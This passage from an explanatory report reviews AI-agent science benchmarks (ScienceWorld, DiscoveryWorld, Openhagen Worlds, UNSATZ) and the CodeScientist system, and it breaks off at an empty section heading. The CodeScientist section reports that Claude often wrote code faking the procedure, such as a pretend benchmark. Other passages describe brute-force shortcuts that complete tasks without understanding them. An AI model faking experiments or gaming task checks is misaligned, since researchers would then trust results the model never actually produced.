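# Peter Clark and AI agents for scientific discovery: ScienceWorld, DiscoveryWorld and CodeScientist

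## From science exams to simulated experiments: ScienceWorld

Peter Clark is an AI researcher and a senior research director at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. For much of his career he built programs that answer questions, especially science questions. More recently he has studied whether agents, programs that repeatedly observe a situation, choose an action and see the result, can do scientific research. This report mostly covers three systems. ScienceWorld (2022) is a simulated house in which agents attempt school experiments, DiscoveryWorld (2024) gives them harder simulated investigations, and CodeScientist (2025) runs its own computer experiments and writes them up. Peter Jansen, of the University of Arizona and Ai2, is an author of all three. Clark is an author of DiscoveryWorld and CodeScientist but not of ScienceWorld.

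Clark received his doctorate from Strathclyde University in 1991 and joined Boeing in 1996. From 2002 he worked there on Project Halo, which aimed to put scientific knowledge into a formal language that a program could reason from. He then moved to Vulcan, the company behind Halo, and helped plan and launch Ai2. He has been senior research director at Ai2 since 2013 and was interim chief executive in 2022–2023. According to his short biography, he leads Aristo, a team of fifteen. Aristo produced the first system to score above 90% on the multiple-choice part of the eighth-grade New York Regents science exam. The result is dated 2018 in Clark's CV and 2019 in other biographies, and the project published its own account in *AI Magazine* in 2020. Since 2024 Clark has also co-led Asta, Ai2's project on agents for research.

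A program may answer that an ice cube on a stove will melt because it has seen many similar sentences or because it has some usable grasp of heat, and an exam score does not distinguish the two. In *ScienceWorld*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) proposed to find out by putting the program in a simulated kitchen and asking it to melt the ice. Ruoyao Wang and Jansen worked at the University of Arizona, Marc-Alexandre Côté at Microsoft Research Montréal and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu at Ai2. Clark was not an author, but the study took its topics from a curriculum list he had co-written, and its largest models started from Macaw, a science question-answering model that he and Oyvind Tafjord had released in 2021.

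Acting also avoids a grading problem. Researchers usually grade a program's explanation against a single reference answer, which can understate its quality by up to 40%. In a simulator, the agent can melt ice on the stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter, and the software only has to check whether the ice has melted.

### A house with working physics

ScienceWorld is a text environment, a simulated world that describes itself in words and accepts typed commands. The agent reads a description of the room, enters a command, reads what happened and chooses again. Now and then the simulator also returns a reward, a number that records progress towards the goal. Formally this is a partially observable Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, of which the agent sees only part (a closed fridge hides its contents), and a rule known as a policy picks the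 action $a_t$. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The house and its grounds have 10 locations and up to 200 types of object. There are 25 actions, some everyday (go, open, pour) and some scientific (connect two terminals, mix the contents of a container, use a thermometer). Combining actions with objects gives roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, few of which make sense.

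A set of simple simulation engines runs behind the text. Objects in the same container exchange heat at a rate that depends on their material, so a metal pot conducts heat better than a ceramic one. Substances change state when they pass their melting or boiling point, and anything that passes its combustion point burns to ash unless the agent puts the fire out. Only series circuits are simulated, but every ordinary object has two invisible terminals, so an agent can wire a fork into a circuit. The chemistry covers a fixed set of mixtures, such as salt water, rust and paint. Plants and animals move through life stages as long as they get what they need, and some plants pass genes to their offspring by Mendel's rules after a bee pollinates them. Agents can also run friction experiments on a one-dimensional inclined plane.

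Wang and colleagues built 30 tasks in the simulator, covering ten topics, from boiling a substance to working out whether a flower colour is a dominant trait. The tasks come in about 7,200 parametric variations, with between 10 and 1,400 per task. The variations differ in the substance, starting room or furniture, and in some the stove is broken, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route. Half of the variations are used for training, and certain substances, plants and animals appear only in the other half. Several tasks come in pairs, one with a familiar object, such as a fork, and one with an invented object ("unknown substance B"). The simulator draws the invented object's properties at random, so a model has to run the experiment to find them, whereas it could answer a question about a fork from what it has read.

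In one ScienceWorld task, the agent starts in a random room and is told to find out whether a metal fork, located around the kitchen, conducts electricity. It must put the fork in a blue box if it does and a green box if it does not. The agent walks to the kitchen and enters "focus on metal fork", a command that declares which object it means to test. It picks up the fork and carries it to the workshop, where a table holds a battery, several wires, a switch and a red light bulb. It connects the battery's cathode to the orange wire, then one terminal of the fork to the cathode of the bulb, and continues wiring until the circuit is complete. It examines the bulb, sees that it is on, and moves the fork to the blue box, which ends the task with the full score of 1.0. The agent also earns partial credit for reaching the room with the fork, reaching the room with the components and making the circuit,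 and its score passes through 0.5 and 0.7 before the end.

Because the scoring gives partial credit, an agent could have a mean score of 0.17 without finishing any experiments. At the last step, the simulator checks only which box the fork is in. An agent can therefore get the right answer by guessing the blue box, and no agent ever has to state that metals conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of actions describes how to do something without explaining why it works. Jansen and Clark returned to this gap in DiscoveryWorld's harder tasks.

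### What the 2022 agents could do

Wang and colleagues tested five agents against a baseline that chose commands at random. Two of them, DRRN and KG-A2C, learned purely by acting. DRRN, a small network, compares the current text with each available command and learns which pairings lead to reward. KG-A2C keeps a graph of facts such as "glass bottle, contains, water", picks a command template such as "open OBJ" and fills in the object. Both trained for 100,000 steps in each of eight parallel copies of the environment, and each attempt ended when the agent succeeded, failed or reached 100 steps.

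Two more agents, each with 11 billion parameters, learned only from transcripts of hand-coded expert programs solving the training variations. One used behavior cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's next action from the task description and the latest observations. The other, a Text Decision Transformer, also took in how much reward the expert still had to collect. In CALM, a language model fine-tuned on the transcripts proposed a shortlist of commands, and a second network learned by trial and error which one to choose.

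At each step the simulator can supply a list of valid commands, and four of the six methods used it at test time. Without the list, the behavior-cloning model produced so many invalid commands that it scored zero, so Wang and colleagues ran its highest-ranked valid suggestion.

| Agent | Parameters | Learned from | Valid-action list | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | none | nothing | yes | about 0.03 |
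| DRRN | 1.5 million | acting | yes | 0.17 |
| KG-A2C | 5.5 million | acting | no | 0.11 |
| CALM | 131 million | transcripts, then acting | no | 0.05 |
| Behavior cloning | 11 billion | transcripts | yes | 0.08 |
| Text Decision Transformer | 11 billion | transcripts | yes | 0.08 |

All the agents did badly. The best of them, DRRN, scored 0.03 on boiling and 0.04 on melting. On Microsoft's page for the paper, Wang and colleagues answered "No, it is not. Yet." to the question in the paper's subtitle, whether your agent is smarter than a fifth-grader.

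The ScienceWorld paper also made the stronger claim that a tiny agent trained by interaction beats a model thousands of times larger that learned from static text, and that agents therefore need grounding in an interactive environment. The low scores are well supported, but this claim is much less certain.

KG-A2C and CALM had to produce workable commands without the valid-action list, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would rank against the other agents on equal terms. The list alone cannot explain why DRRN beat the 11-billion-parameter models, since all of them had it. It may have helped DRRN more, though, because DRRN evaluates every command on the list, while the large models could use only those of their own sixteen suggestions that were also on it. The training also differed. The paper's per-task running times indicate that DRRN trained afresh on each of the 30 tasks, whereas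 the transcript-trained models appear to have learned from one pooled set of examples.

The paper's appendix reports a more damaging result. Wang and colleagues also trained a 770-million-parameter version of Macaw by behavior cloning, on transcripts alone, and it scored 0.17, the same as DRRN. So learning from static demonstrations did as well as learning by acting, at least at that size, although DRRN had only about one five-hundredth of the parameters. The 11-billion-parameter version failed, and Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out a poor choice of training settings as the cause. The appendix also has the closest thing to a direct answer to the question that Aristo left open. At 770 million parameters, a general language model scored 0.15 and a model with prior training on science questions scored 0.17, so exam knowledge added about 0.02.

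The scores for single tasks are another reason for caution. On "find a non-living thing", where the agent must focus on any such object and put it in a box, random choice scored 0.63, DRRN scored 0.56, and every other agent scored lower. Nearly everything in a house is non-living, so a random command often earns most of the credit, and training seems to have made agents less likely to earn that credit by chance. This task accounts for about two-thirds of the random baseline's total score.

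The paired tasks did not work as intended either. If models drew on what they had read, they should have done better with the named fork than with the unknown substance. But DRRN scored 0.07 on the named version and 0.20 on the unknown one, and the other agents scored about the same on both. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled so much to get around the house and handle objects that they never reached the point where knowing the answer would help. That seems right, and it means the 2022 experiment could not separate retrieval from understanding, which the pairs were built to do.

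### CLIN: lessons kept between attempts

Clark's group took up ScienceWorld the following year with a different kind of agent. *CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023), with Jansen as a co-author and Clark as last author, used GPT-4 without changing its parameters. The agent stored what it learned in a written memory. After each attempt, GPT-4 reviewed what had happened and wrote short causal statements saying either that an action "is necessary to" a result or that it "does not contribute to" it, with "may" for tentative lessons and "should" for firmer ones. On the next attempt, one module consulted these lessons and named a goal, such as finding water, and another turned the goal into a command, which the system checked against the valid ones.

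In one environment, for example, the stove was broken and the agent found that a lighter would heat the pot. In another, the stove worked. GPT-4 generalized from the two episodes that heating a substance requires a heat source such as a stove or lighter. In a new house with a broken stove, the agent quickly earned credit by using a lighter.

Majumder and colleagues tested CLIN on 18 ScienceWorld tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. Starting with an empty memory, CLIN scored 48.6 on its first attempt and 62.2 after up to five attempts in the same environment. Lessons from ten other environments raised the first-attempt score to 52.7 and the score after retries to 69.5. Reflexion, an earlier agent that also writes itself notes after a failure, scored 39.4.

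The paper reports that CLIN beat Reflexion by 23 points, 62.2 to 39.4. Only part of that lead comes from the causal memory. On its first attempt, before it had any memory to consult, CLIN already scored nine points above Reflexion's 39.4. Retrying with its lessons added 13.6 points. Reflexion had added 9.8 to the score of ReAct, the simpler agent it builds on, which writes a short thought before each action. In Majumder and colleagues' ablations, naming a goal before acting helped more than writing the lessons as causal statements. Removing the goal step lowered the first-attempt score by 18 points, while letting GPT-4 write free-form advice instead of causal statements lowered the score by 6.

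CLIN's scores also varied widely across tasks. With lessons and retries, it scored 100 on both genetics tasks but 16.3 on boiling, 10.0 on freezing and 11.2 on growing a plant. In one case it had to boil gallium, which requires an oven or blast furnace. Its memory held a lesson about alternative heat sources, but it kept retrieving the one about stoves. It also could not learn about anything it had never tried. In another case it started outdoors and had to make orange paint. It had no record that the house had an art studio, so it tried to extract the colour from an orange.

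The retry scores, including CLIN's 62.2 and 69.5, are not comparable with the 2022 means because they come from repeated attempts at the same environment used for testing. DRRN had far more practice, but on other variations of the task. CLIN's 48.6 on a single first attempt is the fairer score to compare with DRRN's 16.7 on these 18 tasks.

### Scores since then

ScienceWorld became a common test for language-model agents, and later a test bed for CodeScientist's machine-generated experiments. Côté and Ammanabrolu helped add it to a larger collection of text games, *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). In its tests, each model got a three-sentence prompt, 100 steps, and no list of valid commands beyond the templates that the game prints in response to "help". Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 82.3% on 30 ScienceWorld games. Microsoft's *tale suite*, the online leaderboard for the same games,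 lists OpenAI's o3 at 93.1%, the highest ScienceWorld score found. The leaderboard includes no models newer than the first half of 2025, so current models may well do better.

This is the closest later match to the 2022 test, with the same step limit and partial credit. The models had less help with commands than DRRN, but they could restart a spoiled game and played only a small fixed set of games. Cui and colleagues also think it likely that many of the models had seen material from the suite in training. The rise from 0.17 to above 0.9 is too large for these differences to fully explain.

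The leaderboard also bears on the earlier claim about scale. Among Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the score rises from 15.7% with 8 billion parameters to 51.9% with 70 billion, then stays level at 51.8% with 405 billion. Nobody had trained these general-purpose models on ScienceWorld for the test, so their scores are hard to reconcile with the view that an agent must learn such skills by acting in the environment.

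In the transcripts that Cui and colleagues read, which predate o3's entry, the most common failure was ignoring feedback. For example, an agent would use the wrong wording in a command to pick up an object, get an error message and leave the room without the object. Weaker models repeated the same few actions in a loop, and some kept restarting the game.

*State2State* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 succeeded on 49.0% of ScienceWorld tasks and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 48.0%, far below what an older Claude model had scored in TALES. The main reason is almost certainly that *State2State* counts only completed tasks. An attempt that stops at 0.7 counts as 70 points in the TALES average but zero in *State2State*. The paper also sampled tasks at random from a large pool, which probably gives more weight to tasks with many variations.

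Their best result, 56.0%, came from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model that scored 31.5% before this training. It first practised reaching states of the ScienceWorld house found by random exploration, then trained directly on ScienceWorld tasks. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports similar figures, between 50% and 55% over three training runs when the model always takes its top-ranked action. In *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) left the model's parameters unchanged, as CLIN did, but collected experience on the training tasks beforehand, and raised GPT-4-Turbo's success rate 31 points above ReAct's. All three results show how much practice in this one house helps, but they are weaker evidence of how a model would perform in an unfamiliar laboratory.

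Many tests also simplify the house itself. ScienceWorld has an "easy" mode in which the agent can teleport between rooms, containers are already open and flower pots are self-watering. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) describes this mode as common in evaluations of language-model agents, and uses it with a limit of 50 actions and a score of zero for any failed task. Much of the 2022 agents' difficulty was in getting around the house and opening things, so an easy-mode score leaves out a good part of the original test.

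## DiscoveryWorld: can an agent carry out a whole investigation?

A ScienceWorld task, such as the one with the fork, gives the agent both the question and most of the test, but research rarely starts that way. *DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024, with Clark as last author) introduces a simulator that gives the agent a goal but no method. The agent has to form its own hypotheses, design tests, read the results and act on its conclusions.

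In the Space Sick tasks, for example, colonists on the fictional Planet X sometimes feel mildly ill after eating local food, and the agent has to find the cause and stop the illness. The cause is mould on some of the food. Some of the food is also slightly radioactive, which is unrelated to the illness, so an agent that settles on the first odd reading may wrongly blame the radiation.

### The simulator and its three scores

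Planet X is a grid of 32 by 32 tiles, filled with objects that have more than 60 kinds of property, many of them measurable with instruments. At each step the agent reads a list of the objects around it and takes one of 14 actions, such as opening a door, talking to a colonist or using a spectrometer on a soil sample. Unlike human players, agents also get two teleport actions, one to certain named places and one to any object they have already seen. Jansen and colleagues added these because agents are generally poor at finding their way around.

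There are eight themes:

- **Proteomics:** find the animal species whose protein levels do not fit with the rest.
- **Chemistry:** mix a rust remover.
- **Archaeology:** work out which radioisotope, if any, dates artifacts correctly.
- **Reactor Lab:** find the rule that sets a crystal's frequency.
- **Plant Nutrients:** find out what local plants need in order to grow.
- **Space Sick:** trace the illness.
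- **Rocket Science:** measure the planet and calculate a launch.
- **Translation:** learn an unknown language from its surroundings.

Each theme has easy, normal and challenge levels, and each level has five parametric variations, which makes 120 tasks. The variations change the answer. In Proteomics, for example, each variation has new protein data that point to a different animal.

Every task has three scores. The completion score is yes or no. The procedure score gives partial credit for relevant steps, such as using each instrument at least once. The explanatory knowledge score depends on whether the agent stated the rule or cause it was meant to discover.

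### The Reactor Lab, worked through

The Reactor Lab shows why completion and knowledge need separate scores. The agent has several "quantum crystals" and must tune a reactor to each crystal's frequency. At the normal difficulty level, it knows the frequencies of two crystals but not of two others. Instruments measure the crystals' density, temperature, radioactivity, size and spectrum. Frequency is a linear function of one of these properties, but the agent initially knows neither the property nor the function.

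In one version the hidden rule is

$$f = 96d + 102,$$

where $d$ is the density reading and $f$ the frequency. Suppose the two known crystals have readings of 2 and 5 (these readings are invented). Their frequencies are then 294 and 582. The slope is $(582-294)/(5-2) = 96$, the intercept is $294 - 96 \times 2 = 102$, and a crystal with a reading of 3 needs a frequency of $96 \times 3 + 102 = 390$.

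The algebra is easy once the agent knows to use density. But a straight line passes through any two points, so a rule based on temperature or size would fit the two known crystals just as perfectly, as long as their readings differed. To tell the rules apart, the agent has to use them to predict an unknown crystal's frequency and see which prediction starts the reactor.

The agent could also skip all of this and try every frequency. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later study that used the same task, reports that the reactor accepts any setting within 2 Hz of the right one. Settings 4 Hz apart would cover the range from 294 to 582 in 73 tries, and the 25th would work for the crystal that needs 390. An agent that did this for both unknown crystals would complete the task but score zero on knowledge, because the two knowledge questions for this version are whether the agent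 clearly stated that frequency depends on the density reading and whether it gave the linear rule with 96 and 102 in it.

### Three agents built on GPT-4o

Jansen and colleagues tested three agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. None had any practice in DiscoveryWorld, and each started every task from scratch. Runs on easy tasks stopped after 100 steps, and runs on the others stopped after 1,000 steps or once they had cost $125.

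The simplest agent uses ReAct, a design that Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. At every step, GPT-4o gets a prompt with the task, its current surroundings, the possible actions and a running record of what it has thought, done and seen. It writes a short thought and an action, the simulator carries out the action, and the result goes into the record. The record soon exceeds its length limit, so the oldest entries drop out. In practice, the agent saw at most about its last 40 steps. By step 500, it could no longer see a density reading from step 100 unless it had repeated the reading in a recent thought.

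Plan+Execute is meant to keep the record short. GPT-4o writes one step of a plan, such as finding the key to a door, and a ReAct agent carries out only that step and reports whether it succeeded. GPT-4o then writes the next step based on that report.

Hypothesizer keeps notes, as CLIN did, but updates them after every action instead of after each attempt. Each note is either a measurement or a hypothesis marked as confirmed, rejected or pending, with the evidence for that status. Every ten actions, GPT-4o condenses the notes to at most 40 entries. Hypothesizer chooses each action using these notes and its last three actions.

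Hypothesizer's notes from one Proteomics task that it completed show how slowly it could work. At step 31 the agent pointed its protein meter at what it took for a pink animal and found that it was grass. By step 162 it had noted that the vortisquid's two protein levels, 0.38 and 0.46, were well below those of the other species, which were all between 0.67 and 0.87. It then spent several more steps looking for the flag it needed to mark its answer.

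| Agent | Completed: easy, normal, challenge | Knowledge: easy, normal, challenge | Unit tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38%, 18%, 18% | 25%, 14%, 10% | 60% |
| Plan+Execute | 18%, 18%, 15% | 11%, 2%, 1% | 44% |
| Hypothesizer | 28%, 23%, 8% | 34%, 19%, 8% | 64% |

Each completion rate is based on 40 tasks, so 18% is seven tasks and small differences between agents mean little. ReAct scored highest overall on completion and Hypothesizer scored highest on knowledge, though not at every level.

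The unit tests are ten kinds of simple task meant to show whether an agent has the component skills. Jansen and colleagues conclude from them that the agents could handle many of the components of discovery but could not put them together. Scores varied widely by skill. All three agents passed every test of holding a conversation and of handing an object to someone, and Hypothesizer passed every measurement test. But no agent completed more than 20% on the tests of moving through doors, using keys, finding a particular room and dealing with people who move around. So agents may still have failed some of the full tasks because they couldn't get around, as in ScienceWorld, although teleporting should have removed much of that problem.

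The Plant Nutrients results are better evidence that something else was missing. At the normal level, a seed grows only if a specific nutrient is at the right level, and the agent can study a field where only some seeds have sprouted. ReAct earned 91% of the procedure score and completed three of the five tasks, but scored zero on knowledge. An agent could complete the task by copying all five nutrient levels from a spot where a seed had grown, without learning which nutrient mattered.

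An agent that scored zero on knowledge could still have worked out the rule. GPT-4o graded knowledge by reading ReAct's accumulated thoughts or Hypothesizer's notes, so an agent got no credit for a rule it hadn't clearly written down. But Hypothesizer, which had to write down its hypotheses, also scored zero at this level.

An agent can also find the answer but fail to act on it. On the easy Proteomics tasks, Hypothesizer got full marks for knowledge in all five versions but completed only two of them.

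### The comparison with human scientists

Jansen and colleagues hired 11 scientists through the freelancing site Upwork, each with a master's degree or doctorate in a natural science. The scientists had up to an hour for each of the 16 normal and challenge tasks, and they kept notes that the researchers used to grade their knowledge. Not everyone played every task, so each task has between 9 and 11 results. On average, the scientists completed 66% of the tasks and scored 55% on knowledge. On the same two levels, ReAct completed 18% and scored 12% on knowledge.

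The comparison is rough, and most of the differences in conditions favoured the scientists:

- They carried experience from one task to the next, while the agents began each task with no memory of the others.
- They could keep all their notes and use spreadsheets, while the ReAct agent lost its early measurements.
- They saw 24 by 16 tiles of the world at once. The agents' text normally covered only objects within three tiles.

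The agents' main advantage was teleporting. The scientists averaged 717 steps per task, and 628 of those were movement.

The scientists also played only one version of each task, the same one for all of them, whereas the agents' scores are averaged over five versions. If that version was unusually easy or hard, the human score is too high or too low by an unknown amount. It would be fairer to compare the scientists with the agents' scores on that version alone.

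These differences probably do not explain the gap between 66% and 18%, but they make its exact size hard to interpret. The procedure scores are much closer, at 79% for the scientists and 63% for ReAct on both levels. This suggests that ReAct often took many of the right steps and then failed to draw the right conclusion or act on it.

According to the NeurIPS abstract for *DiscoveryWorld*, the difficulty levels are normed to range from straightforward to challenging for scientists with advanced degrees, but the human results follow the levels only loosely. Every player completed the challenge versions of Proteomics and Translation, and the scientists did better on these than on the normal versions. This may be partly because they had practiced on the normal versions.

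People also completed tasks without understanding them. On the challenge level of Archaeology, 36% placed the flag correctly, but the average knowledge score was 9%. Jansen and colleagues report that scientists who got stuck sometimes turned to brute force, such as trying every possible crystal frequency.

Jansen and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulator is a crude version of the physical world with far fewer possible actions, so an agent that does well in it may not make discoveries in a real laboratory. Another limit they give is the expense of testing. They put the cost of a full run at up to $3,360 for ReAct and $8,400 for Hypothesizer, while the total pay for the human study was at most $4,000.

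### Scores for newer models

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so these figures do not measure what present models can do. The newer results cover only parts of DiscoveryWorld, and none comes from the strongest models of late 2026.

EvoBelief's test is more informative. Wang, Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on 12 new versions of the Reactor Lab and of Plant Nutrients at each of two levels, with a limit of 320 actions. They compared ReAct and Hypothesizer with their own agent, in which separate code fits candidate rules to the agent's measurements. The code lets a rule guide the agent only after it has correctly predicted a result it was not fitted to. Each cell below gives task completion, then knowledge.

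| Agent, using GPT-5.4 | Reactor Lab, normal | Reactor Lab, challenge | Plant Nutrients, normal | Plant Nutrients, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 42%, 17% | 50%, 0% |
| Hypothesizer | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 50%, 0% | 75%, 0% |
| EvoBelief | 83%, 79% | 58%, 63% | 75%, 75% | 83%, 33% |

A newer model used with the 2024 agent designs still completed no Reactor Lab tasks. With it, Hypothesizer completed nine of the 12 challenge versions of Plant Nutrients but never earned credit for the rule, so the better model did not eliminate the gap between completing a task and knowing the rule behind it.

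EvoBelief did far better in the Reactor Lab, but its code did the curve fitting, which is a large part of what that task tests. The result is therefore weaker evidence about GPT-5.4 than about how much a system gains from having to test its rules before using them.

An early version of EvoBelief also shows that an agent can find the right rule and still fail the task. It completed none of its six trial runs of Plant Nutrients, although it found the hidden rule in every normal-level run. One reason was that it discarded a correct rule when nothing grew in a plot that had no seed.

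The other recent result, from Gao, Guo and colleagues' *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026), covers only easy tasks. They used GLM-5.3-Flash, a fairly cheap model. With ReAct, it completed seven of 16 tasks (44%), not much above GPT-4o's 38%. Their best agent completed 15, after practising on other versions of the same eight themes and running experiments to check its guesses about hidden rules. They report no knowledge scores, so it is unclear how often the agents could have explained their success.

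### Openhagen Worlds and Unsatz

Two benchmarks from November 2026 leave out the walking and carrying and test only experimental reasoning. Both include results for leading models, and they address the brute-force problem differently.

*Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) presents 27 families of puzzles and simulated laboratories where an agent runs a limited number of experiments and then commits to an answer. In the easiest version of one puzzle, the agent must find one contaminated sample among 32 with five tests. Each test shows whether any sample in a chosen group is contaminated, so the agent has to halve the candidates every time. The agent also sees the complete scoring rule, which is hidden in DiscoveryWorld.

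Before accepting a difficulty level, Lorup runs scripted players on 64 practice versions of the level. A player that reasons well from the evidence must solve at least 75% of them, a plausible player that does not reason must solve no more than 25%, and players using known shortcuts must solve no more than 35%. A level that an agent could pass by trying every frequency would fail this check. But an agent never has to explain its answer in words, so many of the puzzles have no separate measure of explanatory knowledge.

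The hardest tasks are campaigns of eight or more questions about one hidden system, where each answer is final and later questions depend on earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 85% of the harder tier in a pilot with one attempt per level, but only eight of the 14 longest campaigns. The scripted reasoner solved 13 of those 14.

Memory is again part of the difficulty. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 96% of five-stage campaigns built on the contaminated-sample puzzle but 6% of the eight-stage ones, where the agent can no longer see old results and has to decide what to write in a notebook. A limit on how much the model could write per turn also lowered its scores on these tasks.

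In *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), the agent's answer is a working model of a hidden system. One such system has two animal populations that the agent can count and two food supplies that it cannot see. The agent chooses experiments within a fixed budget, such as a run in which one population is held constant, and writes equations to describe the system. A standard program then estimates the numbers in the equations. The score depends only on how well the finished model predicts experiments the agent never saw, including longer runs and conditions outside the ordinary range.

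GPT 6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. The other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Lack of data did not explain most of the failures. In 268 of the 490 failed investigations, the true equations passed the hidden tests once their constants were fitted to the data the agent had collected.

Agents often went wrong by trusting a model because it closely fit their own data. On the two-population system, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash revised its model and cut the error on its own data by 76%. But on the hidden tests, where passing requires an error below 0.1, the revision raised the error from 0.29 to 126.

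An agent is much less likely to predict a system's behaviour correctly by luck than to find the right reactor setting by luck, but correct predictions still don't show that it has explained the system. Ji and colleagues found that 224 of the 230 final models that passed used different terms from the true equations. Many of those differences may be harmless, since different formulas can describe the same behaviour, but others are not. For example, GPT 6 Astra passed on the two-population system with a model that was wrong about which population eats which food.

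## CodeScientist: a system that runs and reports its own experiments

*CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that thinks up its own computer experiments, writes and runs the code, and reports the results as short papers. Clark is again the last author. The system produced results faster than people could read them, and the hard part was finding out which were true. DiscoveryWorld's designers know every hidden rule, so they can check whether an agent found it, but real research has no known answers to check against.

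All the experiments were about AI agents and the simulated worlds researchers test them in. CodeScientist ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but most of its experiments tested a smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, because it was fast and cheap.

### From two papers to a report

CodeScientist generates research ideas by giving Claude two papers, drawn at random from a collection that the researchers supply, and a list of codeblocks. A codeblock is a vetted code example for a common research step, such as calling a language model, building a ReAct agent or comparing two sets of scores. The prompt lists ways to develop an idea from the papers, such as combining them, filling a gap or challenging an assumption. Each idea includes a hypothesis, a metric, a baseline and a list of the code it would need.

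The codeblocks are meant to keep the ideas practical. In early trials, nearly all of Claude's ideas were too complex or too open-ended for the system to carry out. Some, for example, required it to download and modify whatever models the papers mentioned. When Claude is given the list of codeblocks, it tends to propose experiments that they support. This narrows the search, since Claude is less likely to propose an idea that needs an unfamiliar method. *CodeDistiller* (2025) addresses this by automatically turning public code repositories into debugged examples.

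**Planning.** Claude turns the idea into a detailed specification, covering the data, the models and the statistics, and picks the codeblocks to use.

In the building stage, Claude writes a program and runs it in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment that records all output and caps spending. It then reads the code and logs to check whether the experiment ran correctly and followed the plan. If not, it revises the program and tries again, for up to 25 rounds or six hours. It starts with a tiny version that takes minutes and moves to a larger pilot once that works. The debugging prompt includes a warning against writing code that fakes the procedure, such as a pretend benchmark, which Claude often does when it is unsure how to implement something.

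**Reporting.** Claude writes the paper and a short summary, which states whether the results support the hypothesis, contradict it or are inconclusive. It also marks whether the result is interesting enough for a person to look at.

The same plan often leads to different programs, so CodeScientist builds and runs each experiment five times from scratch, then compares the summaries in a meta-analysis. The results count as consistent if at least four of the five runs reach the same verdict, limited if two or fewer finish, and mixed otherwise.

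People choose the papers, prepare the codeblocks, select the ideas worth running, write a few sentences of comment on each idea and check the results. The comments can shape an experiment. For one on combining electrical resistors, the expert suggested counting the answers within 1%, 5% and 10% of the target, and these counts became the experiment's main measures.

### Fifty ideas and six candidate discoveries

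| Stage | Number | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and codeblocks supplied | 57 and 10 | the researchers |
| Ideas generated | about 2,000 | Claude |
| Ideas selected | 50 | a domain expert |
| Experiment runs | 250 | five per idea |
| Runs completed | 41% | Claude, within fixed limits |
| Ideas flagged as interesting | 19 | Claude |
| Passed outside review of the paper | 13 | at least two of three reviewers |
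| Passed inside review of the code | 6 | one of the authors |

Most of the failed runs hit a limit while Claude was still debugging. Of all runs, 32% used up their 25 rounds and 18% ran out of time. Another 9% needed a program longer than Claude could write in one response.

An average run took 131 minutes and cost $4.23. The 250 runs cost about $1,060, or $176 for each of the six candidate discoveries. These figures exclude human labor, which may well have cost more. An expert read through ideas until 50 looked workable, three scientists reviewed 19 papers, and an author examined programs that averaged about 500 lines.

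Six of the 50 ideas succeeded, but this 12% rate applies only to hand-picked ideas. Most of the 2,000 ideas were close variations on each other, often of the form "apply this method to that benchmark". The expert stopped looking after finding 50, so nobody knows what share of the rest would have succeeded.

Jansen and colleagues use the term "candidate discovery" to stress that the results are preliminary. The six are:

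- **Confidence:** GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its predictions about a simulated kitchen are right.
- **Simple and complex states:** the model predicts yes-or-no facts about that kitchen more accurately (94.5%) than full descriptions (81.9%).
- **Building in stages:** a language model writes better simulated environments when it adds the parts in stages.
- **Resistors:** asked to combine standard resistors to reach a target value, GPT-4o-mini came within 1% in 24% of trials. A simple search managed 94%.
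- **Predicting success:** the model correctly predicted whether an action would work 65.7% of the time, against 50% for random guessing.
- **Graph memory:** an agent with a graph for a memory outscored one without on DiscoveryWorld.

The outside reviewers rated the results as incrementally novel at best, and Jansen and colleagues agree. Researchers already knew, for instance, that language models judge their own confidence poorly on other tasks. The paper has no evidence on whether running more ideas, or riskier ones, would lead to more significant discoveries. Several of the results are also measurements of a single small model from 2024 and may not hold for current models.

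### The confidence experiment

This idea came from a 2024 paper, co-written by Clark and Jansen, that measured how accurately language models predict what happens next in a text world. CodeScientist proposed also measuring the models' confidence in their predictions. The original test data were not available in the sandbox, so CodeScientist's program made new data by taking random actions in a cooking game.

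At each step, GPT-4o-mini received the last two observations and the chosen action. It predicted what the game would print next and gave each predicted change a confidence from 0 to 100. After the game responded, a second call to GPT-4o-mini compared the prediction with the outcome and scored each predicted change for accuracy.

Over 50 games and 642 predictions, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.16, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that a randomly chosen accurate prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 54% of the time.

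The measurement is noisier than it looks from those figures. The second call was not given the first call's list of changes, and the program compared a confidence with an accuracy score only if both calls used exactly the same name for the change. Many of the 642 predictions may therefore have been left out of the comparison. Errors by the judging model would also tend to push the correlation towards zero, so they may partly explain the low figure.

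The wording of the finding also matters. Jansen and colleagues use this idea as the example in their diagram of the system, where four of the five runs support the hypothesis that confidence will correlate with accuracy. The candidate discovery is that the correlation is low. Both statements are consistent with a weak positive correlation, such as the 0.335 found in the experiment on predicting success, which used the same model and game.

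### The graph-memory agent

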